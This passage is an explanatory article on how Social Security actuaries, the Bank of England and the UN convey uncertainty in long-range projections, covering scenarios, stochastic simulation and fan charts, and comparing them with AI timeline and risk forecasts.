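# Communicating uncertainty in AI timelines and risk estimates: lessons from pension actuaries and central banks

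## What must a long-range projection tell a policymaker?

Social Security, formally Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance (OASDI), is the public pension and disability programme of the United States. It pays benefits from payroll taxes and the reserves of two trust funds. The programme has cost more than it takes in since 2021, so the reserves are shrinking, and each year its Trustees report to Congress on how long they will last. The year the reserves reach zero is called the depletion date, which the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects to be 2034 for the two funds combined.

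People write laws and plan retirements around projections that reach years or decades ahead, so a publisher has to convey both the figure and how uncertain it is. Pension actuaries and central banks have done this in public for decades, long enough to compare their old figures with what happened. AI forecasters, who estimate when AI will reach some level of ability and how dangerous it might be, have the same job but a much shorter history of doing it.

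The Trustees also used a method called stochastic projection to estimate the uncertainty around their 2034 date. They ran a model of the programme 5,000 times, varying births, wages, inflation and other inputs at random. In 95 percent of the runs the reserves ran out between 2032 and 2039, and in 50 percent they ran out in 2034 or sooner. The Trustees warn that the true range may be wider, because the variation in the model is based on past data.

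Most of this is left out of what the public reads. The Trustees' summary for general readers, *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), gives the third quarter of 2034 as the date the combined trust funds run out and mentions the ranges only in a footnote, without figures. The Social Security Administration's press release, *Projection for Combined Trust Funds Remains Consistent with Prior Year* (2026), has no range at all. Neither does The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032*, whose headline seems to contradict InvestmentNews' *Social Security fund depletion date holds at 2034* (2026). Both headlines are correct because they refer to different funds. The projected date for the retirement fund alone moved from the first quarter of 2033 to the last quarter of 2032, so a shift of one quarter changed the year, while the combined date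 did not change. The combined fund is only a way of presenting the figures, since merging the retirement and disability funds would require a change in the law.

### What has to come with the date

A policymaker first needs a best estimate, a single path to plan around. The Trustees call theirs the intermediate projection, and the 2034 date comes from it.

A policymaker needs to know the range around a projection because remedies take time. A tax increase that takes until 2033 to phase in would arrive in time if the reserves last to 2034 but too late if they run out in 2032, and both years are within the Trustees' range. The range also needs a stated probability. Between 1993 and early 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded area around it, and expected inflation to land inside that area only a little more than half the time. Many readers took the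 edges for upper and lower bounds, according to *The Inflation Report projections* by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, which explains why the Bank replaced the chart.

A long-range projection must also state its conditions. The Social Security Trustees' projected trust fund depletion date of 2034 assumes that Congress will not change the law, although the Trustees urge Congress to change it.

Finally, a long-range projection must tell the policymaker that it will be revised. The Social Security Trustees re-examine their assumptions every year and announce in advance that later reports will modify the projections. It also helps to show how much has changed since the previous edition, and a date alone can hide this. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the combined depletion date stayed at 2034 and the simulated range at 2032 to 2039, but the programme's 75-year shortfall grew from 3.82 to 4.42 percent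 of taxable payroll, mainly because the Trustees now assume fewer births. A policymaker who followed only the date would have missed this increase. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November handles this well by putting the July figure in brackets beside the new one in its main forecast table. For inflation at the end of 2027, the table gives 4.0 percent, with 2.1 in brackets.

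### The vocabulary, in one example

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster simulates a pension fund's future 20 times. The fund runs out of money in 2031 in one run, in 2032 in three, in 2033 in five, in 2034 in four and in 2035 in two. In the other five runs, it runs out in 2036, 2038, 2040, 2042 and 2046.

The mode, the most likely value, is 2033. The median, the value with half the probability on each side, is 2034, since the tenth and eleventh runs both end there. The mean, the average of all 20 runs, is 2035 because the latest runs raise it. These three measures differ when a distribution leans to one side, so a forecaster who publishes "the" central date without naming the measure can mislead readers by up to two years in this small example. In practice, published projections use different measures too. Britton and colleagues described the Bank's central projection as a mode, while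 the middle of the Trustees' simulations is a median.

A percentile is the value below which a given share of the results fall. Nine of the 20 runs end by the close of 2033, so 2033 is the 45th percentile. A percentile band is the range between two percentiles. The 18 runs left after removing the earliest and the latest form a 90 percent band from 2032 to 2042. A fan chart is a line chart whose future part widens into several such bands, shaded by probability.

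Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster publishes many 90 percent bands, about nine in ten should contain the outcome. The bands are too narrow if only six in ten do, and too wide if all of them do over a long run. A single band with one outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, which matters for AI forecasts.

A scenario projects what would follow if stated assumptions held, and it has no probability unless someone assigns one. The Social Security Trustees publish three scenarios, in which the combined funds run out in 2048 on low-cost assumptions, 2034 on intermediate ones and 2032 on high-cost ones. The Trustees say that costs as extreme as either outer case are unlikely, but that they did not design the method to estimate how unlikely. The range from 2032 to 2048 therefore has no stated probability.

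### A value on a date, or the date of an event

A forecast of inflation two years from now estimates a quantity at a fixed date, whereas a forecast of when a trust fund will run out, or when AI will reach a defined capability, estimates the unknown date of an event. The two kinds of forecast differ enough that a format suited to one can mislead when used for the other.

Uncertainty about when an event will happen tends to extend further on the late side than on the early side. Rough arithmetic on Social Security's own figures shows why. The combined reserves began 2026 at 151 percent of a year's cost, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), a brief by Congress's research staff, puts them at 7.3 percent at the start of 2034. That is a fall of about 18 points a year, which would exhaust the reserves in a little over eight years, in 2034. If they fell a third faster,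 at 24 points a year, they would last until 2032, two years less. If they fell a third slower, at 12 points a year, they would last until 2038, four years more. The Trustees' simulated range is lopsided in the same way, running from two years before 2034 to five years after.

An event may also never happen. Under intermediate assumptions, the disability fund is not depleted in the 75 years to 2100, but under high-cost assumptions it runs out in 2049. If one of the 20 invented runs never reached depletion, the mean depletion date would be undefined, while the median would still be 2034. This is a good reason to publish medians for event dates, along with the probability that the event does not happen within the horizon.

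A third difference is that a forecast date can move later simply because time passes. Suppose the invented fund is still solvent at the end of 2033. The nine runs that ended by then are now ruled out, and the median of the remaining 11 is 2035. The forecast has moved a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that the event has not happened yet. Readers tend to suspect a mistake when a published date moves later. Sometimes there was one, but some movement is expected even without a mistake.

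Fixed-date forecasts are far easier to check than predicted event dates. The figure for inflation at the end of 2027 will be published on schedule, and the Bank makes new forecasts several times a year, so many outcomes accumulate. A predicted event date can be compared with only one outcome, possibly decades later. A partial remedy is to restate the date as the probability that the event happens by a given year. By the end of 2034, 13 of the 20 runs have ended, so the chance of depletion by then is 65 percent. Readers can check that forecast at the start of 2035, and a publisher who makes many such forecasts for different events and years builds up a record.

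### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast describes what will happen if certain conditions hold. An unconditional forecast weighs all the conditions that might hold and describes what will happen. Policymakers often mistake the conditional forecasts they receive for unconditional ones.

The depletion date shows how large the gap can be between a projection under current law and a forecast that allows for new legislation. Under current law, the chance that the combined funds are empty by the end of 2034 is 50 percent. If a legislator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Congress will act in time to prevent depletion, the legislator's unconditional chance of depletion is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. (The 80 percent is hypothetical, and no published figure exists to replace it.) The 50 percent figure is the right one for deciding whether to act, while the 10 percent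 figure is closer to what a person planning for retirement wants to know.

Central banks' projections also depend on assumptions, including assumptions about their own decisions. For November's central projection, the Bank of England assumed that oil and gas prices would follow the futures markets, that its own interest rate would follow the path investors expected, and that the government would carry out its 2026 budget. Britton and colleagues noted that in the 1990s the Bank instead assumed constant interest rates, which made its forecasts hard to compare with those of forecasters who let rates move.

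*Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, argues that every conditional forecast is a "what-if" exercise and will justifiably miss when its conditions fail. Its example is the inflation peak of late 2022. The Bank of England's own evaluation found that much of the error in its August 2021 forecast for that quarter came from later changes in the path of energy prices, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and from other global factors. This is a fair defence of the Bank's model, but a weaker defence of the forecast as a guide for people who had to live with the inflation that arrived. It is also open to abuse, because nearly any miss can be blamed on some condition afterwards. Forecasters can guard against this by writing the conditions down beforehand, with numbers, as the Bank does.

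### Who publishes these forecasts

By law the Social Security board has six Trustees, four of them federal officials and two of them representatives of the public, whose seats have been vacant since July 2015. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Economic Assumptions* (2026) explains that staff actuaries do the calculations for the board. They project income and cost for 75 years, long enough to cover the remaining lifetime of virtually everyone now in the system. The board's annual report to Congress takes much the same form every year.

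The Bank of England's forecasts come from its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the UK's main interest rate to keep inflation at 2 percent. The committee looks about three years ahead. In November 2026 it published a central projection and two scenarios, one with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand. It projected inflation at the end of 2027 to be 4.0 percent in the central case, 5.5 percent with higher energy prices and 3.6 percent with weaker demand. It also drew fan charts around the central projection, setting their width from its own forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. In April the Bank had published three scenarios and no central forecast, which Taylor called unusual. Unlike the Trustees, the committee can influence what it forecasts, and it raised the interest rate at its November meeting.

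An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. No statute requires one, and no single body issues it. Some research groups extrapolate trends in computing power or test results. Others survey AI researchers, as AI Impacts has done, and forecasting websites such as Metaculus pool volunteers' estimates. Company executives also name years in interviews and essays. These sources define the event differently. A date for machines that outdo human workers at every task and a date for machines that can replace a firm's programmers are forecasts of different events, even when both are labeled "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The two Social Security headlines differed for the same kind of reason, but readers could look up which fund each one described.

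### How far the likeness goes

An AI timeline forecasts the date of an event, with a long late tail, some chance of "never", and conditions that policy might change. The most similar official forecast is the depletion date, and policymakers need most of the same information from both. But AI timelines have much less past data behind them. The Trustees' actuaries fit their equations to records that run from about 25 years to more than 100, depending on the variable, and the Bank sizes its bands using two decades of its own errors. Publishers of AI timelines have a few years of test scores, on tests that researchers keep replacing as models master them, and few past forecasts that can be scored yet. Their bands therefore depend much more on judgement about which trend to extend and whether it will continue. The Trustees warn that the history behind their own simulations may not contain the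 shifts the future will bring, and this warning applies more strongly to AI timelines.

The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. Everyone agrees that the trust fund held $2.56 trillion at the end of 2025 and agrees on what zero means, so people argue only about how fast it will decline. With AI, people dispute the rate of progress, the endpoint, and whether the tests measure progress towards it. AI forecasts also have no counterpart to "current law", so a forecaster who wants to state a baseline has to decide what to assume about investment, chip supply, regulation and the companies' willingness to slow down, and two careful forecasters may choose differently. Some of those who publish dates also work for the companies building the systems, which gives them both inside knowledge and a commercial stake.

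By law, benefits after depletion fall to what incoming revenue can cover, which the Trustees estimate at 83 percent of the scheduled amount in 2034. No such rule determines what happens after AI reaches a defined capability, so forecasters have to estimate the consequences separately, usually as the probability of a harm that has never occurred. There may be no outcomes against which to check such an estimate.

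## How do pension actuaries build low, middle and high projections?

Actuaries traditionally put a range around a pension projection by running the model three times, once on best-estimate assumptions, once on assumptions that all favour the fund, and once on assumptions that all hurt it. The three results form a scenario triple. The method is easy to follow because it needs no probability theory, but for the same reason it doesn't give the probability that the outcome will fall within the range.

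### Three runs of one model

Social Security's projections centre on the cost rate, the programme's cost in a year as a percentage of taxable payroll (the total earnings on which people pay Social Security tax). According to the Social Security Trustees, the cost rate is essentially the number of beneficiaries times their average benefit, divided by the number of workers times their average taxable earnings. Most assumptions affect these four numbers. Fertility, mortality and immigration change how many workers and beneficiaries there are, disability turns workers into beneficiaries, and wages and prices change average earnings and benefits. The interest rate affects only what the reserves earn, not the cost rate.

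For each variable, the Social Security Trustees choose an "ultimate" value, which the variable reaches in a stated year and then keeps until the projection ends in 2100. Inflation reaches its ultimate value by 2028, the rate of new disability awards by 2035 and fertility in 2050. The Trustees then choose one value that is better for the fund and one that is worse. The low-cost scenario combines all the better values, and the high-cost scenario combines all the worse ones. The table below shows four of the variables from the *2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* (2026), with the results in the last two rows.

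| | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, from 2050 | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| Yearly fall in death rates | 0.27% | 0.73% | 1.24% |
| Yearly growth in real wages | 1.74% | 1.14% | 0.53% |
| Yearly rise in consumer prices | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| **Cost in 2100, as a share of taxable payroll** | 12.99% | 20.02% | 32.51% |
| **Combined reserves run out** | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 |

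Small differences between the inputs compound. Over the 65 years to 2100, average real wages roughly triple in the low-cost scenario, double in the intermediate one and grow by about 40 percent in the high-cost one. The programme's cost rate is 15.37 percent of payroll in 2026. By 2100 it is somewhat lower in the low-cost scenario and more than twice as high in the high-cost one.

"Better" and "worse" describe the effect on the trust fund's finances. A faster fall in death rates therefore counts as worse, because retirees draw benefits for longer. Higher inflation counts as better, because it raises wages and payroll taxes immediately, while the matching increase in benefits arrives about a year later. The low-cost scenario also has more immigrants, lower unemployment, higher real interest rates and fewer new disability awards than the intermediate one, and the high-cost scenario has the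 reverse. Net lawful permanent immigration is 1,000,000 people a year in the low-cost scenario, 788,000 in the intermediate one and 595,000 in the high-cost one.

The scenario names can also mislead, because "low-cost" means low relative to payroll. In dollars, scheduled benefits and other costs are higher in the low-cost scenario, at $2,643 billion in fiscal year 2035 against $2,500 billion in the high-cost one, because higher wages and prices raise benefits too. Payroll tax revenue differs far more, at $2,392 billion that year in the low-cost scenario and $1,713 billion in the high-cost one.

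This difference in revenue also explains why the high-cost depletion date is only two years before the best estimate, while the low-cost date is 14 years after it. In the high-cost scenario, the combined reserves fall by $505 billion in fiscal 2031 and run out the next year. In the low-cost scenario, income nearly covers cost by fiscal 2035, when the reserves fall by only $52 billion with $1.3 trillion left, so they last until 2048.

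The cost rates for 2100 are lopsided in the other direction. The high-cost figure is 12.5 points above the intermediate one, while the low-cost figure is only 7 points below it, even though the inputs are spaced almost evenly. This is because the cost rate is cost divided by payroll, so losing a given number of workers raises it more than gaining the same number lowers it. By 2100 there are 77 beneficiaries for every 100 workers in the high-cost scenario, 53 in the intermediate one and 38 in the low-cost one.

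### What the Trustees say about the range

The Trustees assign no probability to the range. They say the outer scenarios are meant to illustrate circumstances that are, on balance, very good or very bad for the programme, and are "not intended to suggest that all parameters would be likely to differ" in the chosen directions.

The Trustees consider costs outside the range unlikely because the outer scenarios cover a wide range of assumptions. How unlikely a combined result is also depends on whether those assumptions tend to move together. A slide in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026), a presentation to other actuaries, goes further and says that the low-cost and high-cost paths roughly coincide with the middle 95 percent of simulated outcomes. The slide's chart shows annual cost rates, and the 95 percent figure does not apply to depletion dates,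 because the simulated range for those ends in 2039, nine years before the low-cost date.

Official judgements make little use of the low and high scenarios. The Trustees' test of whether the funds are adequate for the next ten years uses only the intermediate assumptions. In a 2023 report on the accuracy of the projections, the Congressional Research Service also concentrated on the intermediate scenario, reasoning that the factors are unlikely to all move the same way. That choice is reasonable, but it again leaves members of Congress with a single projection.

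### One assumption at a time

Besides the three scenarios, the Trustees publish nine sensitivity tests. In each test, they change one assumption in the intermediate scenario to its low-cost or high-cost value and run the model again. The table below shows the effect on the 75-year shortfall, which is 4.42 percent of taxable payroll in the intermediate scenario.

| Assumption changed | Shortfall at the low-cost value | Shortfall at the high-cost value |
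|---|---|---|
| Real wage growth | 3.27 | 5.61 |
| Fertility | 3.67 | 5.23 |
| Death rates | 3.76 | 5.20 |
| Immigration | 4.00 | 4.86 |
| New disability awards | 4.08 | 4.75 |
| Real interest rate | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Share of earnings subject to tax | 4.24 | 4.62 |
| Inflation | 4.28 | 4.57 |
| Disability benefits ending | 4.34 | 4.46 |
| **Full scenario** | 0.64 | 9.42 |

The tests show that disagreements with the Trustees about wages or births matter much more to the projected shortfall than disagreements about inflation. The Trustees also give rules of thumb, such as that each change of 0.1 children per woman moves the shortfall by about 0.22 points. These work quite well. This year the Trustees lowered their fertility assumption from 1.90 to 1.75, which should have added 0.33 points by this rule. The Social Security Administration reports that the fertility updates added 0.35.

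The depletion date barely changes in the sensitivity tests. In 17 of the 18 runs the combined reserves still run out in 2034, and in the other, which assumes faster wage growth, they run out in 2035. Some of the assumptions act too slowly to matter by then, since a child born in 2027 will not be paying payroll taxes in 2034. But the low-cost values together delay depletion by 14 years, although none of the tested values delays it by more than one year on its own. A policymaker who saw only the sensitivity tests would think the date almost certain, while one who saw only the low, middle and high projections would think it could fall anywhere in a 16-year range.

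The separate effects of the nine favourable changes add up to a 3.96-point reduction in the shortfall, compared with 3.78 points in the full low-cost scenario. The unfavourable changes add up to a 4.20-point increase, but the full high-cost scenario increases the shortfall by 5.00 points. The extra 0.8 points presumably come from bad assumptions making one another worse, as when there are fewer workers and each also earns less, and from variables such as unemployment that are not tested separately.

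### How unlikely is a stacked scenario?

Suppose that a pension fund's cost depends on six equally important drivers, that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that their effects add up. An actuary builds the high-cost scenario by setting each driver at its 90th percentile, so that each has a 10 percent chance of turning out worse. The total cost has a 10 percent chance of exceeding this scenario only if the drivers are perfectly correlated.

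The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the middle. If each of the six drivers has a standard deviation of 1, the high-cost scenario is 6 × 1.28, or 7.69, above the middle. If the drivers are also independent, their errors partly cancel because some will usually be high while others are low, and the standard deviation of the total is only √6, or 2.45. The scenario is then 7.69 / 2.45 = 3.14 standard deviations above the middle, and the chance of a worse result is about 0.08 percent, or one in 1,200.

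Correlation measures how closely two drivers move together, from 0 (no tendency to) to 1 (perfectly together). If every pair has the same correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the total is √(6 + 30*r*), because six drivers make 30 ordered pairs. If *r* is 0.5, the standard deviation is 4.58, the scenario is only 1.68 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a worse result is about 5 percent.

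| Correlation between drivers | Chance of a result worse than the high-cost scenario | Chance of a result between the low-cost and high-cost scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% |

Every row has the same inputs and published range, but a result worse than the high-cost scenario is over a hundred times more likely in the last row than in the first. A reader who does not know the correlation therefore cannot tell from the three projections how likely such a result is. To build a true 90th-percentile scenario from six drivers, an actuary would have to set each at only about its 70th percentile if the drivers were independent, or about its 84th if their correlation were 0.5.

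The Trustees' nine unequal drivers combine in almost the same way as six equal ones. If the nine were independent, and each high-cost or low-cost value were equally hard to exceed, the combined change would be the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or about 1.7 points in each direction. Adding the changes instead gives about 4 points, which is 2.4 times as much, roughly the same ratio as for six equal drivers. On this rough calculation, independent drivers would put the shortfall between about 2.8 and 6.2 percent of payroll, and a shortfall above that range would be as likely as any one driver being worse than its high-cost value. The published scenarios run from 0.64 to 9.42 percent.

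In a real pension system, the assumptions are probably partly correlated. A long slump would raise unemployment and hold down wages and prices, all of which hurt the fund. It is harder to see why low birth rates would accompany rapid gains in old-age survival. The Trustees state neither the correlation between assumptions nor the percentile of each one in their three scenarios, so readers have to guess both to estimate how likely a scenario is.

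### The UN's population variants

The United Nations has published world population projections since 1951, and its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) is the 28th edition. For much of that time the UN expressed uncertainty mainly through high and low variants around a medium one. These differ from the medium variant only in fertility, which ends up half a child per woman higher or lower.

The variants change only fertility, so they don't stack errors across variables, but they do stack them across countries, because the half child applies to every country at once. Missing by half a child is fairly ordinary for one country but extreme for the whole world, since the forecasts for well over a hundred countries would have to miss by that much in the same direction, as if their errors had a correlation of 1. The variants also leave out any error in death rates and migration, which makes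 them too narrow in places where migration drives population change.

The UN has since moved towards probabilities. It introduced a probabilistic model of fertility in its 2010 revision and first published probabilistic projections of international migration in 2024. In AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion*, John Wilmoth, head of the UN Population Division, put the chance that world population will peak this century at about 80 percent, compared with around 30 percent in the UN's projections a decade earlier. Population might peak in the low variant and keep growing in the high one, but readers could not work out the probability of a peak from that. A shift that large in ten years is a reminder that a stated probability depends on its model and can be badly off. The UN still publishes the variants alongside the probabilities to answer "what if" questions.

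### The case for triples, and the case against

The main advantage of low, middle and high projections is that people can check and dispute them. The Trustees' key assumptions fit on one page. A critic who thinks women will have 1.6 children on average can see that this falls between two published values and roughly estimate its effect on the shortfall. The projections use no random draws, so anyone who runs the same model on the same assumptions gets the same answer.

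Each scenario is also a single path from start to finish. The workers of 2070 are the children born in the 2040s of that same scenario, plus immigrants, minus deaths. The Trustees note that the points on a percentile line in a chart of simulations may come from a different run each year, so the line may not show a single path. A reader who wants to see how a bad future would unfold year by year therefore needs a scenario.

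Low, middle and high projections are especially useful when all three lead to the same conclusion. The retirement fund alone runs out in 2035 on low-cost assumptions, 2032 on intermediate ones and 2031 on high-cost ones. The Trustees conclude that lawmakers will very likely have to raise income or cut costs, and for that decision it hardly matters how likely each projection is. A pessimistic projection can also serve as a safety margin. Congress's 1977 changes were supposed to balance the programme for about 50 years, but by 1980 the Trustees were warning that the retirement fund would fall short by early 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress therefore used pessimistic assumptions for the near term and best estimates for the longer term when it wrote the 1983 reforms.

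The most serious objection is that the range between the low and high projections has no probability attached. This year the Trustees cut their best estimate of fertility from 1.90 to 1.75, a change more than 40 percent as large as the 0.35 gap between the new estimate and either the low or high value. Without a probability, readers can't judge whether a revision of that size in one year is surprising or routine. A probability would also help with decisions that involve trade-offs, such as how much to raise taxes now to guard against a bad outcome that may never come.

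The assumptions within each scenario may also not fit together, even though the population arithmetic is consistent. In the low-cost scenario, real wages triple by 2100 while death rates fall only about 16 percent, less than half the fall in the intermediate scenario. A country could become much richer while its people live barely longer, but few demographers would predict it. The actuaries combine the two assumptions only because both help the fund. A scenario with a single cause, such as the Bank of England's scenario for higher energy prices, is more likely to be coherent.

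Whether an assumption moves in the "bad" direction also depends on the measure the actuary uses. Higher fertility improves Social Security's finances over 75 years but makes them very slightly worse over the first 25, because more parents leave work and more children qualify for benefits before any of the extra children start paying taxes. The high-cost scenario assumes low interest rates, which reduce what the reserves earn. But once the reserves are gone, the Trustees explain, low rates also slow the growth of the accumulated shortfall, so the shortfall in this scenario is smaller than it would be with higher rates.

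Some of these problems would be easy to fix. A publisher could state the percentile at which it sets each assumption and how strongly it expects the assumptions to move together. With this information and tests that vary one assumption at a time, like those the Trustees already publish, a reader could estimate how unlikely the low and high projections are.

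## How do simulated pension projections assign probabilities?

Actuaries can have a computer draw thousands of combinations of assumptions at random instead of choosing three themselves. Each draw produces one possible future for the pension fund, and the share of those futures in which the money runs out by, say, 2034 is the estimated probability that it will. The Social Security Trustees have published a stochastic projection of this kind alongside their three scenarios since 2003. Unlike the scenarios, it gives probabilities, but these depend on the rules for drawing the inputs, which the actuaries base mostly on past data.

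### From one equation to 5,000 futures

*A Stochastic Model of the Long-Range Financial Status of the OASDI Program* (Bye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of the model used for the Trustees' 2023 report. The model has 55 equations, one for each input that varies at random. Forty-two give the yearly change in death rates for different ages and sexes, and the other 13 cover fertility, migration, unemployment, inflation, interest rates, wage growth and disability.

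One of the simplest gives the number of people who arrive each year without permanent residence, such as students, temporary workers and unauthorised migrants:

*O*ₜ = *M*ₜ + 0.66 × (*O*ₜ₋₁ − *M*ₜ₋₁) + *ε*ₜ

- *O*ₜ is the number of arrivals in year *t*, and *O*ₜ₋₁ is the number in the year before.
- *M*ₜ is the normal level for year *t* in this run of the model, and *M*ₜ₋₁ is the normal level for the year before.
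- 0.66 is the share of last year's departure from normal that carries over into this year. The actuaries estimated it from data for 1999 to 2020.
- *ε*ₜ is a random shock, which the computer draws afresh each year. Its typical size matches the errors the equation would have made in the past.

Suppose the normal level is 1.2 million arrivals a year, which is the Trustees' current assumption for 2035 onwards, and a shock lifts one year to 1.5 million. Without further shocks, arrivals over the next three years would be 1.40, 1.33 and 1.29 million, because the excess shrinks by a third each year. In an actual run a new shock comes every year, so arrivals fluctuate around the normal level.

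The other equations follow the same pattern with more terms. Fertility depends on its values in the previous four years and on last year's shock, with coefficients fitted to births since 1917. Unemployment, inflation and interest rates each depend on the values of all three in the previous two years. Wage growth depends on unemployment, but unemployment explains only about 10 percent of its past variation, so most of the variation in simulated wages comes from the shocks.

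The actuaries centre every equation on the Trustees' intermediate assumption. Before the 2021 report, the central value, *M*ₜ, equalled that assumption in all 5,000 runs. The shocks made individual years uncertain, but high and low years tend to cancel out over time, which pulled each run's long-run averages towards the assumption. This effect was weak for fertility. When the actuaries ran the 2023 version in the older way, the 75-year average still ranged from 1.53 to 2.37 children per woman in 95 percent of runs, around an assumed 1.97. The flaw in the older method was that it treated the central value as certain, although past data give only an estimate of it.

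Since 2021 each run has had its own normal level:

*M*ₜ = *T*ₜ + *p*ₜ × *d*

Here *T*ₜ is the Trustees' intermediate assumption for year *t*, and *d* is a random shift that the computer draws once and uses throughout the run. The size of the shift depends on how precisely past data determine the variable's average. The factor *p*ₜ phases the shift in, rising from 0.1 in the first year to 1 in the tenth. In the 2023 version, this change widened the 95 percent range for the 75-year shortfall by about a quarter, from 1.68–6.39 percent of taxable payroll to 1.18–7.17 percent. The actuaries also tried varying the other coefficients, such as the 0.66, but kept them fixed because some runs then produced swings that grew without limit.

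Once the computer has drawn 75 years of inputs, it calculates the population, the numbers of workers and beneficiaries, and the programme's finances, much as the Trustees' scenario model does. After 5,000 runs, it sorts the results. The 95 percent range for any measure leaves out the 125 lowest and 125 highest results.

### Percentile lines are not paths

The Trustees chart the simulated cost rate as a set of lines, one for each percentile. The top line shows the 97.5th percentile for each year separately, not the path of one bad future, so the run that is on that line in 2050 may be far from it in 2060.

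A hypothetical model with only three runs shows why this matters. The table gives the cost rate in each half of the 75 years, as a percentage of payroll.

| | First half | Second half | 75-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Run B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Run C | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| **Highest in each column** | 25 | 25 | 20 |

A chart of this model would have a top line at 25 throughout, although no run stays at 25 and every run averages 20. The correct band spans 15 to 25 for a single period but has no width for a run's average.

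The same thing happens to a lesser degree with Social Security. A run that followed the 97.5th percentile line throughout would have to be among the worst 2.5 percent in every year, and the chance of that is far below 2.5 percent. A legislator asking what the programme might cost in 2100 should therefore use the band for that year, but one setting a tax rate to last 75 years needs the band for the 75-year shortfall, because adding up the top line of the chart would greatly exaggerate the risk.

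### The 2026 results beside the three scenarios

The Social Security Trustees publish six measures both ways. The 75-year shortfall in this table is their "actuarial balance" with the sign reversed. The unfunded obligation is the value in today's money of all shortfalls to 2100, minus current reserves.

| | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost | Simulated median | 80 percent range | 95 percent range |
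|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reserves run out | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 | 2034 | 2033–2037 | 2032–2039 |
| 75-year shortfall, % of payroll | 0.64 | 4.42 | 9.42 | 4.38 | 2.75–6.47 | 1.86–7.87 |
| Cost in 2100, % of payroll | 12.99 | 20.02 | 32.51 | 20.51 | 15.94–27.47 | 13.79–32.43 |
| Cost in 2100, % of GDP | 4.79 | 6.69 | 9.92 | 6.84 | 5.35–9.07 | 4.64–10.66 |
| Unfunded obligation, $ trillion | 4.3 | 29.3 | 50.7 | 29.4 | 15.2–53.4 | 10.2–71.8 |
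| First year after which cost always exceeds non-interest income | None by 2100 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026–2076 |

The simulated medians are close to the intermediate figures because the actuaries centred the simulation on the same assumptions. The match therefore doesn't corroborate the intermediate projection, and if those assumptions are wrong, the medians are wrong too.

The ranges are more informative. The simulation and the scenarios give similar early ends for the range of depletion dates but different late ends, since at most 2.5 percent of runs have the reserves lasting past 2039. In 2023, the low-cost scenario had a 75-year shortfall of only 0.10 percent of payroll, and Bye and colleagues report that just five of that year's 5,000 simulation runs did better than break even. A future about as good as the low-cost scenario therefore had a probability of roughly one in a thousand.

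For four of the six measures, including the depletion date and the 75-year shortfall, the 95 percent range lies inside the range of the scenarios. This is mainly because the scenarios make the assumptions all favorable or all unfavorable, while in a simulated run a bad draw for births may come with a good one for wages. Bye and colleagues measured how much each group of inputs contributes by letting one group vary at a time. The standard deviation of the 75-year shortfall was 0.84 points when only the economic inputs varied, 0.82 for fertility, 0.76 for death rates, 0.42 for new disability awards, 0.12 for immigration and 0.02 for recoveries from disability. These add up to 2.98, but the standard deviation was 1.51 when everything varied together. If the groups were independent, it would be 1.47, the square root of the sum of the squares, so the groups are almost unrelated in the model.

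The simulation also lets individual inputs vary much more than the scenarios do, which widens its ranges. In 2023, the low-cost and high-cost scenarios assumed 2.20 and 1.70 children per woman, while the simulated average over the last 50 years of the projection ran from 1.32 to 2.67. For cost in 2100 as a share of payroll, the wider inputs happen to offset the partial cancelling, so the two ranges are nearly identical. For the 75-year shortfall, yearly ups and downs also cancel over time, so the simulated range is only about two-thirds as wide as the range of the scenarios.

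### Where the simulated range is wider

The 95 percent range extends beyond the scenarios at both ends for cost as a share of GDP, but only at the top for the unfunded obligation. The Trustees don't explain these two cases individually, though readers can infer a likely reason from their figures.

Dividing a scenario's cost as a share of GDP by its cost as a share of payroll gives payroll as a share of GDP. In 2100 this is about 37 percent in the low-cost scenario, 33 percent in the intermediate one and 31 percent in the high-cost one. Because payroll is a smaller share of GDP when cost relative to payroll is higher, the low-cost and high-cost scenarios are closer together when the Trustees restate them as shares of GDP. The simulation lacks this link because it takes the relationship between taxable payroll and the wider economy from the intermediate assumptions. Its implied payroll share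 is about 33 or 34 percent at both ends of the range.

The unfunded obligation is in dollars, so it also depends on the size of the payroll. The high-cost shortfall would exceed $60 trillion if applied to the intermediate scenario's payroll, but the published high-cost figure is $50.7 trillion because that scenario has fewer workers and lower wages. Low interest rates also increase the obligation, because they raise the present value of distant shortfalls, which are larger than near-term ones (Congressional Budget Office [CBO], 2019). The scenarios pair low interest rates only with slow wage growth, whereas some simulated runs combine low rates with fast wage growth and produce very large dollar figures. As a result, more than one run in ten has a larger unfunded obligation than the high-cost scenario, so that scenario is not a near-worst case on this measure.

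The Trustees do discuss interest rates at length for a seventh measure, the accumulated shortfall as a multiple of one year's cost. The effect is the opposite for this measure, because the high-cost scenario's low rates hold down the accumulated debt. In the simulation, interest rates are essentially unrelated to cost, so some futures with high costs also have high rates, and the 95 percent range extends well below the high-cost path. The Trustees say interest rates make no significant difference to the depletion date.

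### What the probabilities leave out

The 95 percent range contains 95 percent of the model's runs. The real programme's outcome has a 95 percent probability of falling inside it only if the model's randomness resembles the world's, and the Trustees list several reasons to doubt that it does.

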